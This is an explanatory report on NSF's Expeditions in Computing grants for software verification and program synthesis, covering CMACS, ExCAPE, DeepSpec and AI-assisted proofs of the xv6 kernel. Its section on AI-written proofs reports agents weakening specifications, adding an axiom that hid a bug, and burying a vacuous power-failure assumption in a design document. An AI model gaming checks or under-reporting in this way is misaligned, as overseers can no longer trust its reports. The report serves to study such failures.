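# The NSF Expeditions in Computing program and its awards for software verification and trustworthy AI

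## How NSF selects and funds an Expedition

Expeditions in Computing is a grant program of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the basic research at American universities. NSF's Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) runs the program and made the first awards in 2008. Each funded project, called an Expedition, usually brings together researchers from several universities. An Expedition can now receive up to $15 million over seven years, which makes it one of CISE's largest single investments.

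Most Expeditions have been on subjects unrelated to software correctness, such as climate data, quantum computing, synthetic biology and insect-sized robots. Four have worked on showing that a program does what its designers meant, or on constructing such a program automatically. CMACS (2009) worked on checking models of complex systems, and ExCAPE (2012) on generating programs. DeepSpec (2016) worked on proofs that layers of software and hardware fit together, and Understanding the World Through Code (2020) on using data to learn models that people can read as programs. NSF did not fund any of the four as AI safety research.

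They all share a few basic ideas, which an elevator can illustrate. A specification states precisely what the elevator's controller must do, but not how. For example, the doors must never open while the car is moving, and every call must eventually bring a car. The second rule is needed because an elevator that never moves would satisfy the first. Testers can ride the elevator a thousand times and still miss the one sequence of button presses that breaks a rule. Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive automatic checking to establish that the controller, or a model of it, meets the specification in every possible run.

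If the controller does break a rule, a checking tool can often return a counterexample, a specific run that ends in the failure. For example, someone might press "door open" in the half second after the controller signals the motor to start. In program synthesis, the engineer supplies the specification, examples of correct behavior, or both, and a tool constructs the controller. Both methods depend on the quality of the specification. If nobody wrote down that the doors must stay open long enough for a wheelchair, neither a proof nor a synthesized controller will guarantee it.

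### From $10 million to $15 million

NSF's 2007 call for proposals, *Expeditions in Computing* (NSF 07-592), set the original terms, offering each project up to $2 million a year for five years. CISE planned to make three awards in a competition each year, so that fifteen Expeditions would be running at once after five years. NSF called the program "underconstrained by design" and let applicants choose their subjects. An Expedition was larger than CISE's existing grants for projects with several investigators, which paid up to $1 million a year, and smaller than NSF's big research centers, which received $3 million to $4 million a year for ten or eleven years.

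NSF roughly kept to its plan at first, making fourteen awards from 2008 to 2012 against the fifteen planned. The agency's own list, *Expeditions in Computing Awards*, shows four in 2008, three in 2009, three in 2010, none in 2011 and four in 2012. The pace then slowed, with two awards in 2013 and no more until 2016. Since then, NSF has announced two or three every second year. The total reached 22 after the 2018 round and 30 after the 2024 round. EMSNow's *NSF invests $30 million to pursue transformative advances at frontiers of computing* also gives the count of 22.

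In 2020, NSF's *Expeditions in Computing (Expeditions)* (NSF 20-544) raised the maximum award to $15 million and the length to seven years. NSF reasoned that the problems best suited to the program had become more complex and more dependent on data, and that work meant to benefit society needed collaborators from outside computing. Larger teams of this kind also take longer to get started. The extra money mostly pays for the longer duration, since average annual funding for a full-size Expedition rose only from $2 million to about $2.14 million, before adjusting for inflation. The program as a whole did not grow, because up to $60 million every two years is equivalent to the 2007 figure of $30 million a year.

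The $15 million, seven-year terms did not apply to the three awards announced in March 2020, one of which was Understanding the World Through Code. NSF gave each of those $10 million, under a program that then funded projects for up to five years. The first preliminary proposals under the new terms were not due until June 2020. The two sets of figures are easy to confuse because they appeared within weeks of each other. Wright (2020), in *NSF Announces New Expeditions in Computing Awards*, a post on the Computing Community Consortium's blog, reported the March awards but described the program with the new figures. All four awards on verification and synthesis date from the $10 million period.

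Some later projects received less than the $15 million maximum. The three 2024 awards totaled $36 million, an average of $12 million each, and ExecutiveGov's *Three Expeditions in Computing Research Projects to Receive NSF Funding* describes the Harvard-led one as a five-year project. Mind in Vitro, a 2022 award for computing with living neurons, did receive the full $15 million over seven years, according to University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Karin Dahmen part of NSF Expedition in Computing*.

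The most recent completed competition, with full proposals due on 9 July 2025, probably produced at least one award. Princeton Engineering's *Initiative to develop brain-computer interfaces receives $15 million in federal funding* (4 December 2026) announced an Expedition on devices that link brains and computers. The summary does not tie the award to a particular round, but the timing fits because NSF had told applicants to plan to start about 11 months after the deadline.

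In 2020, NSF described the program's steady state as 10 to 12 active Expeditions, but in 2026 it described it as six to eight. Both solicitations call for two to four awards per competition, with a competition every two years. If awards last seven years, three per competition would sustain ten or eleven active projects, and two would sustain seven. The lower figure suggests that NSF expects to make about two awards per competition, or to make shorter ones. It also matches the six Expeditions now active, which are the two awarded in 2022, the three awarded in 2024 and the new Princeton project.

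### Choosing the projects

The current competition has two stages. It follows NSF 26-525, *Expeditions in Computing (Expeditions)* (2026), which NSF posted on 17 August 2026.

Preliminary proposals were due on 2 December 2026. Each team describes its goals, its research, and how it will organize itself in at most 11 pages. It adds a one-page summary, a one-page budget for all seven years, and lists of the people and institutions involved. It also emails NSF a single slide for the review panel's discussion. Based on these documents, NSF invites some teams to submit a full proposal of up to 25 pages, due on 27 July 2027. NSF returns uninvited full proposals unread. Applicants should plan to start about 11 months after the full-proposal deadline, so the winners of this round will probably begin work in the middle of 2028 and could continue until 2035.

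Each person may take part in only one proposal per competition, whether as principal investigator (the researcher in charge), co-leader or other senior staff. If someone is listed on two preliminary proposals, NSF keeps the one that arrived first and returns the other. A university may submit any number of proposals. Companies, national laboratories and foreign organizations can join a project only if they fund their own participation.

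In its 2007 solicitation, NSF promised to invite no more than twenty teams to the second stage and planned to make three awards, which implied at least a 15 percent chance for an invited team. A team's chance at the outset was lower, depending on how many teams the preliminary review rejected.

NSF reviews Expeditions proposals much as it does other grant proposals. After a compliance check, a program officer and, in most cases, three or more outside experts read each one. The experts may write separate reviews, meet as a panel, or hold a "reverse site review", in which the applicants travel to the reviewers. Everyone applies NSF's two general criteria: intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society).

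For Expeditions, NSF also requires reviewers to decide whether the research goals are important, large or complex enough to justify this much money, and whether the plan needs seven years. Reviewers also judge whether the leaders have the experience and capacity to run a complicated research enterprise, whether the team includes a project coordinator with defined duties, and whether the collaboration plan is likely to work.

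NSF wants objectives that a set of smaller grants with similar total resources could not achieve. CISE's core programs still fund projects at up to about $1 million a year, so an Expedition's $15 million could instead pay for two of those over the same seven years. A project like DeepSpec can easily justify a single large award, because proofs about separate layers are of limited use together unless the people working on each layer agree on what it guarantees to the next. The case is much harder to make for a collection of loosely related studies. In either case, reviewers have to guess how the smaller grants would turn out.

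Past winners may apply again in open competition, but they must propose substantially new research topics. In earlier rounds, some researchers won a second award in the same field as their first. Carla Gomes of Cornell led Expeditions on computational sustainability in 2008 and 2016, and Erik Winfree of Caltech led two on molecular programming, in 2008 and 2013.

The 2026 instructions no longer require every full proposal to include a plan, up to two pages long, for bringing underrepresented groups into computing, as the 2020 terms did. NSF has also dropped the 2020 terms' Innovation Transition awards, which gave teams near the end of an Expedition up to $1.5 million to match larger sums from industry. This removes one source of further support for work that is almost ready for industrial use, as verification tools sometimes are at the end of a grant.

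### How the money arrives

NSF divides the seven years into three phases and makes the later money depend on inspections, which it calls site visits.

| Years | NSF's name for the phase | Maximum funding | Condition for the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Acceleration | $3 million in total | Winning the award |
| 3–5 | Steady state | $9 million, at up to $3 million a year | Satisfactory site visit in year 2 |
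| 6–7 | Wrap-up | $3 million in total | Satisfactory site visit in year 5 |

The visit in year 2 matters most because $12 million of the award still depends on it. If NSF stops a project at that point, it has committed at most $3 million, a fifth of the total. By the visit in year 5, only the last $3 million is at stake. The current terms also put less money at risk before the first visit than the 2007 terms did. Those terms had a single visit at the end of year 2, by which time a project drawing $2 million a year would have used 40 percent of its budget.

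The decisive review comes in year 2, when a team may be well organized but have few results, because NSF encourages teams to spend their first two years on planning and recruitment. It encourages them to keep the last two years for more ambitious goals discovered along the way. NSF can add visits in years 4 and 6 if it thinks them necessary, and an unsatisfactory result at any visit can hold up later funding.

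Two further conditions come from Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. One is that NSF may now prefer institutions with lower indirect cost rates when proposals are otherwise equal after merit review. Indirect costs are the share of a grant that a university takes for buildings, administration and other overheads. The effect of this preference will depend on how often reviewers rate proposals equally.

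The other condition, which could matter more, is "termination for convenience." NSF warns applicants that awards may include provisions that let the government end a grant without finding that the recipient did anything wrong. In the same solicitation, NSF says Expeditions are long to give scientists time and autonomy for projects whose main results may take years to appear. Under such a provision, a team could lose its funding even after passing both site visits, and it would have to consider that risk when hiring doctoral students for five years.

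### The four awards among the rest

NSF includes formal methods and verification in its list of past Expeditions topics, but none of the three past successes that its 2026 solicitation describes at length is a verification project. The 2008 award for a programmable mobile internet helped develop software-defined networking, which lets operators control a network through programs and is now standard in data centers. RoboBees, from 2009, produced the first controlled flight of an insect-scale robot and a manufacturing technique with uses in surgical robotics. A 2012 project at Berkeley on large-scale data analysis supported several startups. NSF chose these examples from 30 awards for a document meant to attract proposals, so they are poor evidence of how a typical Expedition turns out.

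The 2026 solicitation also suggests subjects for new proposals, including new architectures for intelligence, robotics, next-generation networks, and mathematical theories of how systems "learn, generalize, and can be interpreted". The last of these overlaps with work on understanding AI systems. Formal verification is not named. The list is explicitly open-ended, so a verification team can still apply, but it will have to justify its subject with little support from the solicitation.

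The table follows the years in NSF's list and adds the Princeton award of 2026.

| Year | Verification and synthesis | Other awards |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | | Computational intractability (Princeton); computational sustainability (Cornell); programmable mobile internet (Stanford); molecular programming (Caltech) |
| 2009 | CMACS, listed as Formal Analysis of Complex Systems (Carnegie Mellon, led by Edmund Clarke) | RoboBees (Harvard); customizable computing (UCLA) |
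| 2010 | | Software for variable hardware (UC San Diego); climate data (Minnesota); computational behavioral science (Georgia Tech) |
| 2012 | ExCAPE (Pennsylvania, led by Rajeev Alur) | Large-scale data analysis (Berkeley); compiling physical machines (MIT); socially assistive robots (Yale) |
| 2013 | | Molecular programming (Caltech); visual cortex on silicon (Penn State) |
| 2016 | DeepSpec, listed as The Science of Deep Specification (Princeton, led by Andrew Appel) | Living computing (Boston University); computational sustainability (Cornell) |
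| 2018 | | Real-time decisions on live data (Berkeley); practical-scale quantum computing (Chicago); imaging through scattered light (Rice) |
| 2020 | Understanding the World Through Code (MIT, led by Armando Solar-Lezama) | Computational epidemiology (Virginia); coherent Ising machines (Stanford) |
| 2022 | | Computing with living neurons (Illinois); superconducting computation (Southern California) |
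| 2024 | | Sustainable computing (Harvard); learning-directed operating systems (Texas at Austin); computational decarbonization (Massachusetts Amherst) |
| 2026 | | Brain-computer interfaces (Princeton) |

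## CMACS and ExCAPE: checking models and generating programs

CMACS and ExCAPE both relied on automatic checking. CMACS researchers used it to analyze models of engines, heart cells and tumors. ExCAPE researchers used it to search for a correct program, with each failed check guiding the next attempt.

### CMACS: software, physics and chance

The $10 million for CMACS (Computational Modeling and Analysis for Complex Systems) came from the economic stimulus act of 2009. Edmund Clarke, who co-invented model checking, led the project. The award summary in Stony Brook University's *ARRA* describes a plan to extend the established methods of model checking and abstract interpretation to systems with continuous motion and random behavior. The test problems included pancreatic cancer, irregular heartbeat, and control systems for cars and aircraft.

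A model checker explores every state a model can reach to check whether a stated property always holds. For the elevator, a state might record the floor, doors, direction of travel and waiting calls. The number of states multiplies with each added detail, so symbolic model checkers use formulas to represent whole sets of states at once. *Analysis of intercellular signal transduction in the tumor microenvironment* (Gong, 2013) applied this technique to a model of three interacting cells with about 10^44 possible states.

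Abstract interpretation saves work by tracking approximate descriptions, such as ranges, instead of exact values. If an elevator's speed is between 0 and 2 meters per second and one command can add at most 1, the analysis records a new range of 0 to 3. If the whole range is within the speed limit, no run can break the limit. If part of the range is above the limit, the analysis raises an alarm, which may be false because the range can include speeds that no actual run produces.

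Continuous physics makes checking much harder. An elevator's position can take infinitely many values and follows differential equations, while its software switches abruptly between modes such as accelerating and braking. Engineers call this combination a hybrid system. Even when the equations are linear, no algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it will ever reach a given state.

*Parameter Synthesis for Cardiac Cell Hybrid Models Using δ-Decisions* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2014) avoided this limit by accepting a small, one-sided error. Its solver, dReal, receives a formula stating that a model reaches some state within a fixed number of mode changes. It may loosen each inequality slightly, for example from "greater than 0" to "greater than −0.0001". If dReal returns "unsatisfiable", the original formula is false, so the model cannot reach that state within that number of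 mode changes. The opposite result means only that the loosened formula is true, so dReal may report that a model can reach an unsafe state when it cannot.

The team tested two published models of the electrical signal in a human heart cell. Cells from the outer layer of the heart wall produce a spike followed by a dome. In 0.06 seconds, dReal proved that one of the models could not produce this shape for any parameter values in the tested range. The other model passed the test after 7,904 seconds. The team also found that a cell in that model never leaves its resting state if a certain parameter is below 0.006. Real cells that stop responding in this way can cause dangerous heart rhythms. The CMACS grant paid for part of this work.

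For systems with random behavior, CMACS researchers also used statistical model checking. They simulated a system many times, checked each run against the property, and estimated the probability that the property holds. A standard formula gives a sufficient number of runs:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimate, and δ is the acceptable chance of a larger error. For an error of 0.01 at 99 percent confidence, both are 0.01, and n is about 26,500. Because n does not depend on the size of the system, the method can handle models far too large for exhaustive checking.

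In *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013) tested a fuel controller for a gasoline engine that tolerates one faulty sensor but shuts the engine down if two fail together. They added random faults to three sensors and estimated how often the engine would run for 100 seconds without losing fuel for a full second. When each sensor failed about every 30 seconds, the estimate was 99.6 percent and took 227 runs. When the sensors failed about every 3, 7 and 8 seconds, the estimate was 36 percent and took 15,205 runs. The number of runs varies because the method stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which happens sooner when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. The CMACS grant, General Motors and other sources funded the work.

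Results like these are evidence, not proof. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs has about a three-in-four chance of not appearing in any of the 26,500 simulations. The estimated failure rate would then be zero, which is still accurate to within 0.01, but a manufacturer with a million such engines on the road would see the failure regularly. The estimate also depends on the fault rates the researchers put into the model.

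The method has a further weakness in biology, where many of the numbers in a model are unknown. Gong, Zuliani and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis and verification of the HMGB1 signaling pathway*, modeled a protein that is overabundant in many cancers, using 31 kinds of molecule and 59 reactions. They tested whether a high level of the protein had at least a 90 percent chance of activating half of a growth-promoting enzyme within 20 minutes. With 100,000 molecules of the protein, all 22 runs succeeded and the checker accepted the claim. With 1,000 molecules, it rejected the claim after all nine runs failed. The model also reproduced several known features of cancer cells, but this is weak support for it because the researchers had chosen some of the unknown values to match earlier experiments.

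Some CMACS researchers worked on proving properties of hybrid systems instead of simulating them. *CMACS* (Clarke, 2011), an overview of the project, lists a cruise-control protocol that André Platzer and his colleagues could prove would prevent collisions. Such a proof could also apply to a car driven by a learned neural network, without anyone having to analyze the network, if a monitor overrode every action the protocol forbids. The guarantee would still depend on the proof's equations accurately describing the real car and road.

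### ExCAPE: searching for a program

ExCAPE (Expeditions in Computer Augmented Program Engineering) brought together researchers from nine universities. Its leader, Rajeev Alur, used parallel parking to explain the aim in an interview with Penn Today. The programmer would state the goal of ending up in the space without hitting anything, and sketch a strategy of pulling ahead, backing up, turning and straightening out. The tool would then work out exactly when to turn and by how much.

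Researchers had long tried to derive programs from logical proofs that a solution exists, but this was hard to automate. ExCAPE's main alternative was syntax-guided synthesis (SyGuS). A SyGuS problem consists of a logical specification and a grammar that defines the allowed programs. The task is to find an allowed program that meets the specification for every input.

*Search-based Program Synthesis*, a review article on the method, uses the example of a program that returns the larger of two integers, x and y. The specification requires the output to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. No program can meet it if the grammar allows only sums of x, y and constants, but there is a solution if the grammar also allows "if–then–else".

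Most SyGuS solvers find it by counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A component called the learner proposes a program that is correct on a short list of inputs. A verifier then looks for any input on which the program fails. If it finds one, that input joins the list and the learner tries again. For the larger of two integers, the search could go like this:

| Round | Inputs (x, y) the program must handle | Learner's proposal | Counterexample |
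|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | x | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | y | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) | x + y | (1, 1) |
| 5 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) | if x ≤ y then y else x | None |

The learner used only four inputs, but the final program is correct for all pairs of integers. The verifier guarantees this. It is usually an SMT solver, a tool that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true. Here it determines whether any x and y would violate the specification.

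### What limits the search

The learner has the harder job. The simplest learner tries every program in order of size, and the number of programs grows exponentially with size. A good solver discards programs that duplicate another's results on the inputs seen so far. If the only input is (0, 1), x gives the same result as 0 and y the same result as 1, so the solver can drop the two constants and build larger programs from x and y alone. This saves a lot of work, but the growth is still exponential. Each new counterexample can also separate programs that had given the same results, so the solver has to start listing programs again.

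ExCAPE paid for a common problem format, a collection of more than 1,500 test problems and an annual competition, which began in 2014. In the first competition, only one solver could find a program that returns the largest of three numbers, and none could do it for four. By 2017, solvers could do it for 21 numbers. The program for 21 had a size of 1,621 and took 2,100 seconds to find, while problems with up to ten numbers took less than five seconds each. Solvers also went from solving none of a set of bit-manipulation problems in 2014 to solving all of them in 2017.

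Part of the improvement came from dividing the search. EUSolver, which won the main category in 2017, searches for small expressions, such as x and y, that are each correct on some of the inputs, and separately for tests, such as x ≤ y. It then combines them into a decision tree using a standard machine learning technique, so it does not have to try every large program that contains an "if".

This works well for finding the largest of several numbers, because the answer consists of many small pieces. It is weaker evidence of how the method would perform on ordinary software. The solvers did best at finding a single function with a complete specification and a restrictive grammar. The competition format did not allow recursive functions, in which a program calls itself. Someone also had to write the specification in logic, which few programmers do.

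Some small problems were still worth solving, such as protecting encryption circuits from timing attacks. An attacker can sometimes learn a secret key by measuring how long a circuit takes to respond. One defense is to make every path through the circuit equally long. Researchers wrote this rule into the grammar and used the specification to require the same outputs as the original circuit. EUSolver then found a protected circuit that was smaller than one experts had designed by hand.

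ExCAPE researchers also worked on education, including Automata Tutor, a website that grades students' exercises on simple abstract machines and gives feedback on their mistakes. The best-known product of program synthesis from this period is FlashFill, the Microsoft Excel feature that fills in a column from a few examples. It came from Microsoft research published in 2011, not from ExCAPE, but the competition later used FlashFill tasks as test problems.

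### From programs to controllers

Work on control systems combined the methods of the two projects. Designing a controller means finding settings that meet a requirement in every state the system might be in, which has the same logical form as a SyGuS problem. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, combined counterexample-guided synthesis with dReal's tolerance for small errors and solved control problems that existing solvers could not. Kong and Gao had worked with Clarke on the heart-cell study, and Solar-Lezama later led the 2020 Expedition.

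This approach matters for learned controllers because dReal's formulas can include exponentials and other smooth functions, and combinations of them. Many neural networks consist of such functions, so an engineer can use dReal to check whether a network will ever steer a modeled system into an unsafe state. The main obstacle is computing time. Even the simpler problem of finding one bad state is NP-complete for a broad class of functions, so no known method is fast in every case. One of the heart-cell questions took more than two hours, though its formula had only 89 variables.

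### Language models as the proposer

Language models now write most automatically generated programs. They work from a request in ordinary language, without a grammar or a logical specification. They can also propose a long program without first trying all the shorter ones, so they avoid the main limit on the SyGuS solvers. *Search-based Program Synthesis* had already suggested that machine learning could help the solvers scale.

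A language model can replace the learner in CEGIS with little change to the rest of the loop. The model generates a program, the verifier checks it, and any counterexample goes into the next prompt. The verifier examines only the program, so a program that passes has the same guarantee no matter who or what wrote it. Users do not have to trust the model if they have good reason to trust the verifier and the specification.

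Replacing a grammar-based solver with a language model gives up some guarantees. A solver that tries every program in order of size finds the shortest solution, and if the grammar allows only finitely many programs, it can also show when none of them works. When a language model runs out of attempts, the user does not know whether the task was impossible. Dropping the grammar can also remove a safety requirement. In the encryption example, the grammar required equal path lengths. Without it, a model's circuit could produce all the right outputs and still leak the key, so the user would have to check the path lengths separately.

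As with the elevator doors, the guarantee covers only what the specification states. Without the condition that the output must equal one of the two integers, a program that returns the larger number plus one would pass. The guarantee also depends on how accurately the verifier models the computer. The formula (x + y)/2 gives the correct average in ordinary arithmetic, but on a real machine the sum can be too large to store. A verifier that assumes integers of unlimited size would accept a program that fails in use.

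If the same language model writes both the specification and the program, both may depart from the request in the same way, and the program will still pass the check. A person still needs to read the specification, which can be much easier than reading the program. For example, the specification for finding the largest of 21 numbers has 22 short conditions, while the program that the 2017 solvers found has a size of 1,621.

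## DeepSpec: proving that layers of software and hardware fit together

DeepSpec (The Science of Deep Specification) worked on making the correctness proofs for the separate parts of a computer system fit together. A program's proof rests on assumptions about the compiler, operating system and processor beneath it. If another team verified the operating system under slightly different assumptions, the combined system can fail even though both proofs are valid. For example, the program's proof may rely on each network message arriving whole, while the operating system may deliver it in pieces.

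Andrew Appel's group at Princeton shared the five-year, $10 million award with teams at the University of Pennsylvania, Yale and MIT. Penn's share of about $3.4 million ran from December 2015 to November 2021, according to Grantome, a database of research grants.

### What makes a specification deep

The DeepSpec researchers wrote their proofs in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. The user defines a program and its specification in a precise language, states a theorem about them, and builds a proof with some help from automated search. A small core program then checks every step against the rules of logic. Finding the proof can take years, but a reader who trusts the core checker needs to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses.

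Appel, Beringer and colleagues (2017), in *The Science of Deep Specification*, called a specification "deep" if it had four properties. In workshop slides with the same title, Pierce (2019) defined them roughly as follows:

- Formal: it is mathematically rigorous.
- Rich: it expresses the intended behavior of complex software precisely.
- Live: a tool automatically checks it against the actual code, not just a model.
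- Two-sided: both the implementers of a component and its clients (the people whose programs rely on it) use it.

Suppose the specification of a sorting routine requires only that the output be in ascending order. A routine that always returns an empty list meets it, and so does one that replaces every number with zero. The specification is formal, and a tool can check the code against it, but it is not rich enough. The implementer may never notice this flaw, because a correct sorting routine can still be proved to meet the specification.

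A client trying to prove that a program finds the median exam mark will notice the gap, because the proof depends on the sorted list containing the same marks as the original, each the same number of times. The specification does not guarantee this, so the client cannot finish the proof. The implementer's proof prevents the opposite mistake, a specification that requires more than the routine does. These proofs reveal only the gaps that matter to some client. If no client's proof depends on the routine's running time, they will not reveal that the specification sets no limit on it.

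Adding a client late can take a lot of extra work. Pierce's example was seL4, a kernel from outside DeepSpec. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, devices and running programs. The original specification and proof took about 20 person-years. The same team later built a tool for setting up secure systems, in which programs at different security levels cannot interfere with each other. Proving the tool correct took about four person-years, including 1.5 spent upgrading the kernel's specification and proof.

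The old specification was a problem for secrecy because it sometimes allowed several behaviors and left the choice to the kernel. A secret could influence that choice, and another program could then learn the secret by watching what the kernel did. Leaving the choice open is harmless if the goal is to show that the kernel never does anything forbidden.

### The chain from program to processor

DeepSpec's main chain had four parts:

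| Layer | Part | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Verified Software Toolchain (VST), from Princeton | Proving that a C program meets its specification |
| Compiler | CompCert, by Xavier Leroy, from outside the project | Translating C into machine code that provably behaves the same way |
| Operating system | CertiKOS, from Yale | Running programs on a kernel with a correctness proof |
| Processor | Kami, from MIT | Designing processors and proving that they carry out their instructions correctly |

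CompCert was already strong evidence that the approach could work. Pierce quoted researchers who had spent about six years of computer time testing it with random programs. It was the only compiler they tested in which they could not find wrong machine code. Programs compiled with CompCert ran about 90 percent as fast as those compiled with GCC, a standard compiler, at a low optimization setting. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) reports that CompCert's back end took about two person-years and 37,000 lines of Coq, with about six lines of verification for each line of compiler code.

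Kami was an attempt to do something similar for hardware. With proof assistants, engineers can verify a full hardware system one part at a time and prove a design correct for any number of processor cores at once, but according to MIT CSAIL, they had rarely done either.

Pierce's goal was a "single QED" for a web server. One theorem would cover the server and CertiKOS, compiled with CompCert, loaded into memory, and connected to a Kami processor. It would guarantee that everything clients saw over the network was consistent with the server's specification.

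Each team had its own way to describe behavior, so they first needed a common one. They settled on interaction trees, which represent every possible exchange between a program and its surroundings. At each point, the program finishes with a result, takes a silent internal step, or produces a visible event. After a visible event, the tree has a branch for each possible response. For example, the tree for a program that repeats each number it receives has an input event with one branch per number. Each branch leads to an output of that number and then back to the start. Researchers can use the same tree in proofs and in automated tests.

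### Two end-to-end results

The first major test of these connections was a small network server written in C. When a client sends a message, the server stores it and returns the message it had stored before. In *From C to Interaction Trees*, Koh, Li and colleagues (2018) specified a simpler server that handles one client at a time. The C server handles many at once, and the network can delay and reorder their messages. The team proved that whatever the clients observe could have come from the simpler server. They also tested the compiled program against the same specification by sending it random messages.

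Their theorem allows the server to stop at any time, because a network can lose every message after a certain point and clients cannot distinguish that from a stopped server. The elevator example has a similar gap, since a car that never moves keeps its doors safely shut.

The proof also assumed that the operating system's network functions worked as described. The team had only partly connected one of these functions to CertiKOS's own proofs. The two sets of proofs used different versions of Coq and different mathematical models of memory. The code for TCP, the protocol that delivers data reliably and in order, had no proof.

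The second result included the processor. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) verified a controller that switches a light on and off in response to network commands. They represented the application, device drivers, compiler and processor as one mathematical object in Coq. The processor uses RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. In *The Verified IoT Lightbulb*, Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues (2020) called it the first DeepSpec result to cover the project's whole scope, though with much simpler pieces. They had started with a commercial microcontroller and an ordinary compiler, then replaced the hardware and software separately with verified versions.

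The team needed only standard mathematical axioms for its proof, and MIT CSAIL's *High-Assurance Hardware* describes the theorem as covering "everything digital". A user still has to trust that the physical chip matches the design and that the network card and light work properly. The project also took a lot of work for a light switch. Andres Erbsen's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, describes the wider research that included this system as the work of several people over several years.

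The controller avoided the hardest connections. The subteams that built it were all at MIT, and they used MIT's own compiler instead of CompCert. The controller also had no operating system, and its processor had a single core and no interrupts, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) point out in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They also describe a later project that connected VST proofs to CertiKOS, but only for simple programs that read from and write to a console. In 2019, researchers at Yale and MIT were still working on the link between CertiKOS and RISC-V. Nobody appears to have finished proving Pierce's theorem for a web server running on CertiKOS and a Kami processor.

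MIT researchers extended the light-switch work in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024). They verified all the software on a device that changes a setting only after receiving an authenticated message. Their theorem refers to no programming language except machine code, so users do not have to trust a compiler.

DeepSpec also trained people in these methods through summer schools and teaching materials. Interaction trees have stayed in use since the grant ended. A 2024 summer school at the University of Oregon included lectures on them, and *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) applies them to the boundary between compilers and hardware.

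### When AI writes the proofs

Proofs take so much work that most software developers have not used them. The first correctness proofs for seL4 took 480,000 lines of specifications and proofs, according to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field. The amount of proof can also grow faster than the program. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a verified engine that generates machine code while a program runs. An early version had about 45 lines of proof for each line of C, and the ratio rose to about 75 to 1 after its developers added optimizations.

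AI agents can now write proofs on this scale. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, both at MIT, used Anthropic's Claude Code to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system with a kernel of 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The project took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Agents wrote nearly 1.3 million, and other tools generated the rest. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and rented cloud computers cost extra.

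The two researchers designed the framework and many of the intermediate specifications. They typed 6,058 prompts, half of them 13 words or shorter. Up to eight agent sessions ran at once, each editing proofs, running Rocq and trying again when Rocq rejected something. Even if both researchers worked on nothing else, the project took only about seven months of human effort.

The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years is rough, since the kernels and their theorems differ. The xv6 proof covers several processor cores running at once, power failures and the kernel's machine code. One of its theorems guarantees that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few permitted error messages. But the proof does not guarantee that the system will respond at all. It also does not guarantee that one program cannot obtain another's secret data, whereas seL4's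 team did prove security properties of that kind.

The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of them the kind of mismatch DeepSpec was meant to address. In one case, two parts of the kernel sent text to the same device, and each had a valid proof. When the researchers tried to combine the proofs, they found that both assumed exclusive control of the device. If both parts wrote at once, they could overfill its buffer.

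Agents also make the proofs easier to maintain. Any change to xv6 moves the addresses in its machine code and breaks many proofs. An agent typically repaired them in about 35 minutes. The slowest repair took 12.2 hours, after a change that altered the specification as well as most of the addresses.

### The specification becomes the hard part

Because Rocq checked the proofs, the researchers did not have to read most of the 1.6 million lines. But Rocq cannot check whether a theorem states what they intended. Early in the project, agents sometimes changed a function's specification to make the proof easier, or weakened it until it guaranteed nothing useful. One agent missed a bug, and instead changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid the bug.

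The most serious case was the proof that files survive a power failure. The theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every failure, so it did not show that any saved file would survive. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the projects were finished. They later proved a corrected version of the theorem.

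Two-sided specifications caught many of the smaller errors. When one function relied on another, a weak specification for the second made the first impossible to prove. Nothing else relies on the final theorem in this way, so people have to check its statement by reading it. For the theorem about typed commands, they have to read 4,627 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines for an existing model of the RISC-V processor. This is far less than the whole proof but still a lot to read carefully.

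The definitions also have to match the real world. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their hardware model with an emulator, a physical circuit board and a simulated processor. Their 77 tests revealed 35 discrepancies. In one, the model disk carried out requests in order, while the emulated disk could reorder them. A proof based on the old model would have passed Rocq's check without covering reordered requests.

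AI can help with specifications too. The researchers asked agents to attempt proofs of rough specifications, expecting the proofs to fail, and used the failures to find missing cases. But someone still had to decide what the system should guarantee. Changing existing specifications took more time than any other part of the work.

### From the software around an AI to the AI itself

The xv6 proof covers a sandbox, a restricted environment for running unverified programs. If an AI agent ran inside it, the agent could not corrupt the kernel or change any file it had not been given access to. The theorem does not restrict what the agent prints, so the agent could still give a user dangerous medical advice or persuade someone to run harmful code on another computer.

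This proof is about the software around an AI system. Like the cruise-control proof from CMACS, it does not require anyone to understand how the AI works. Its value depends on how much harm the AI could do with the access it still has.

David Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about the AI's behavior as well. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they propose combining a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within the model. They point out that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety. They would require developers of systems above some level of risk or capability to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in their safety. They think systems with such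 guarantees could remain competitive.

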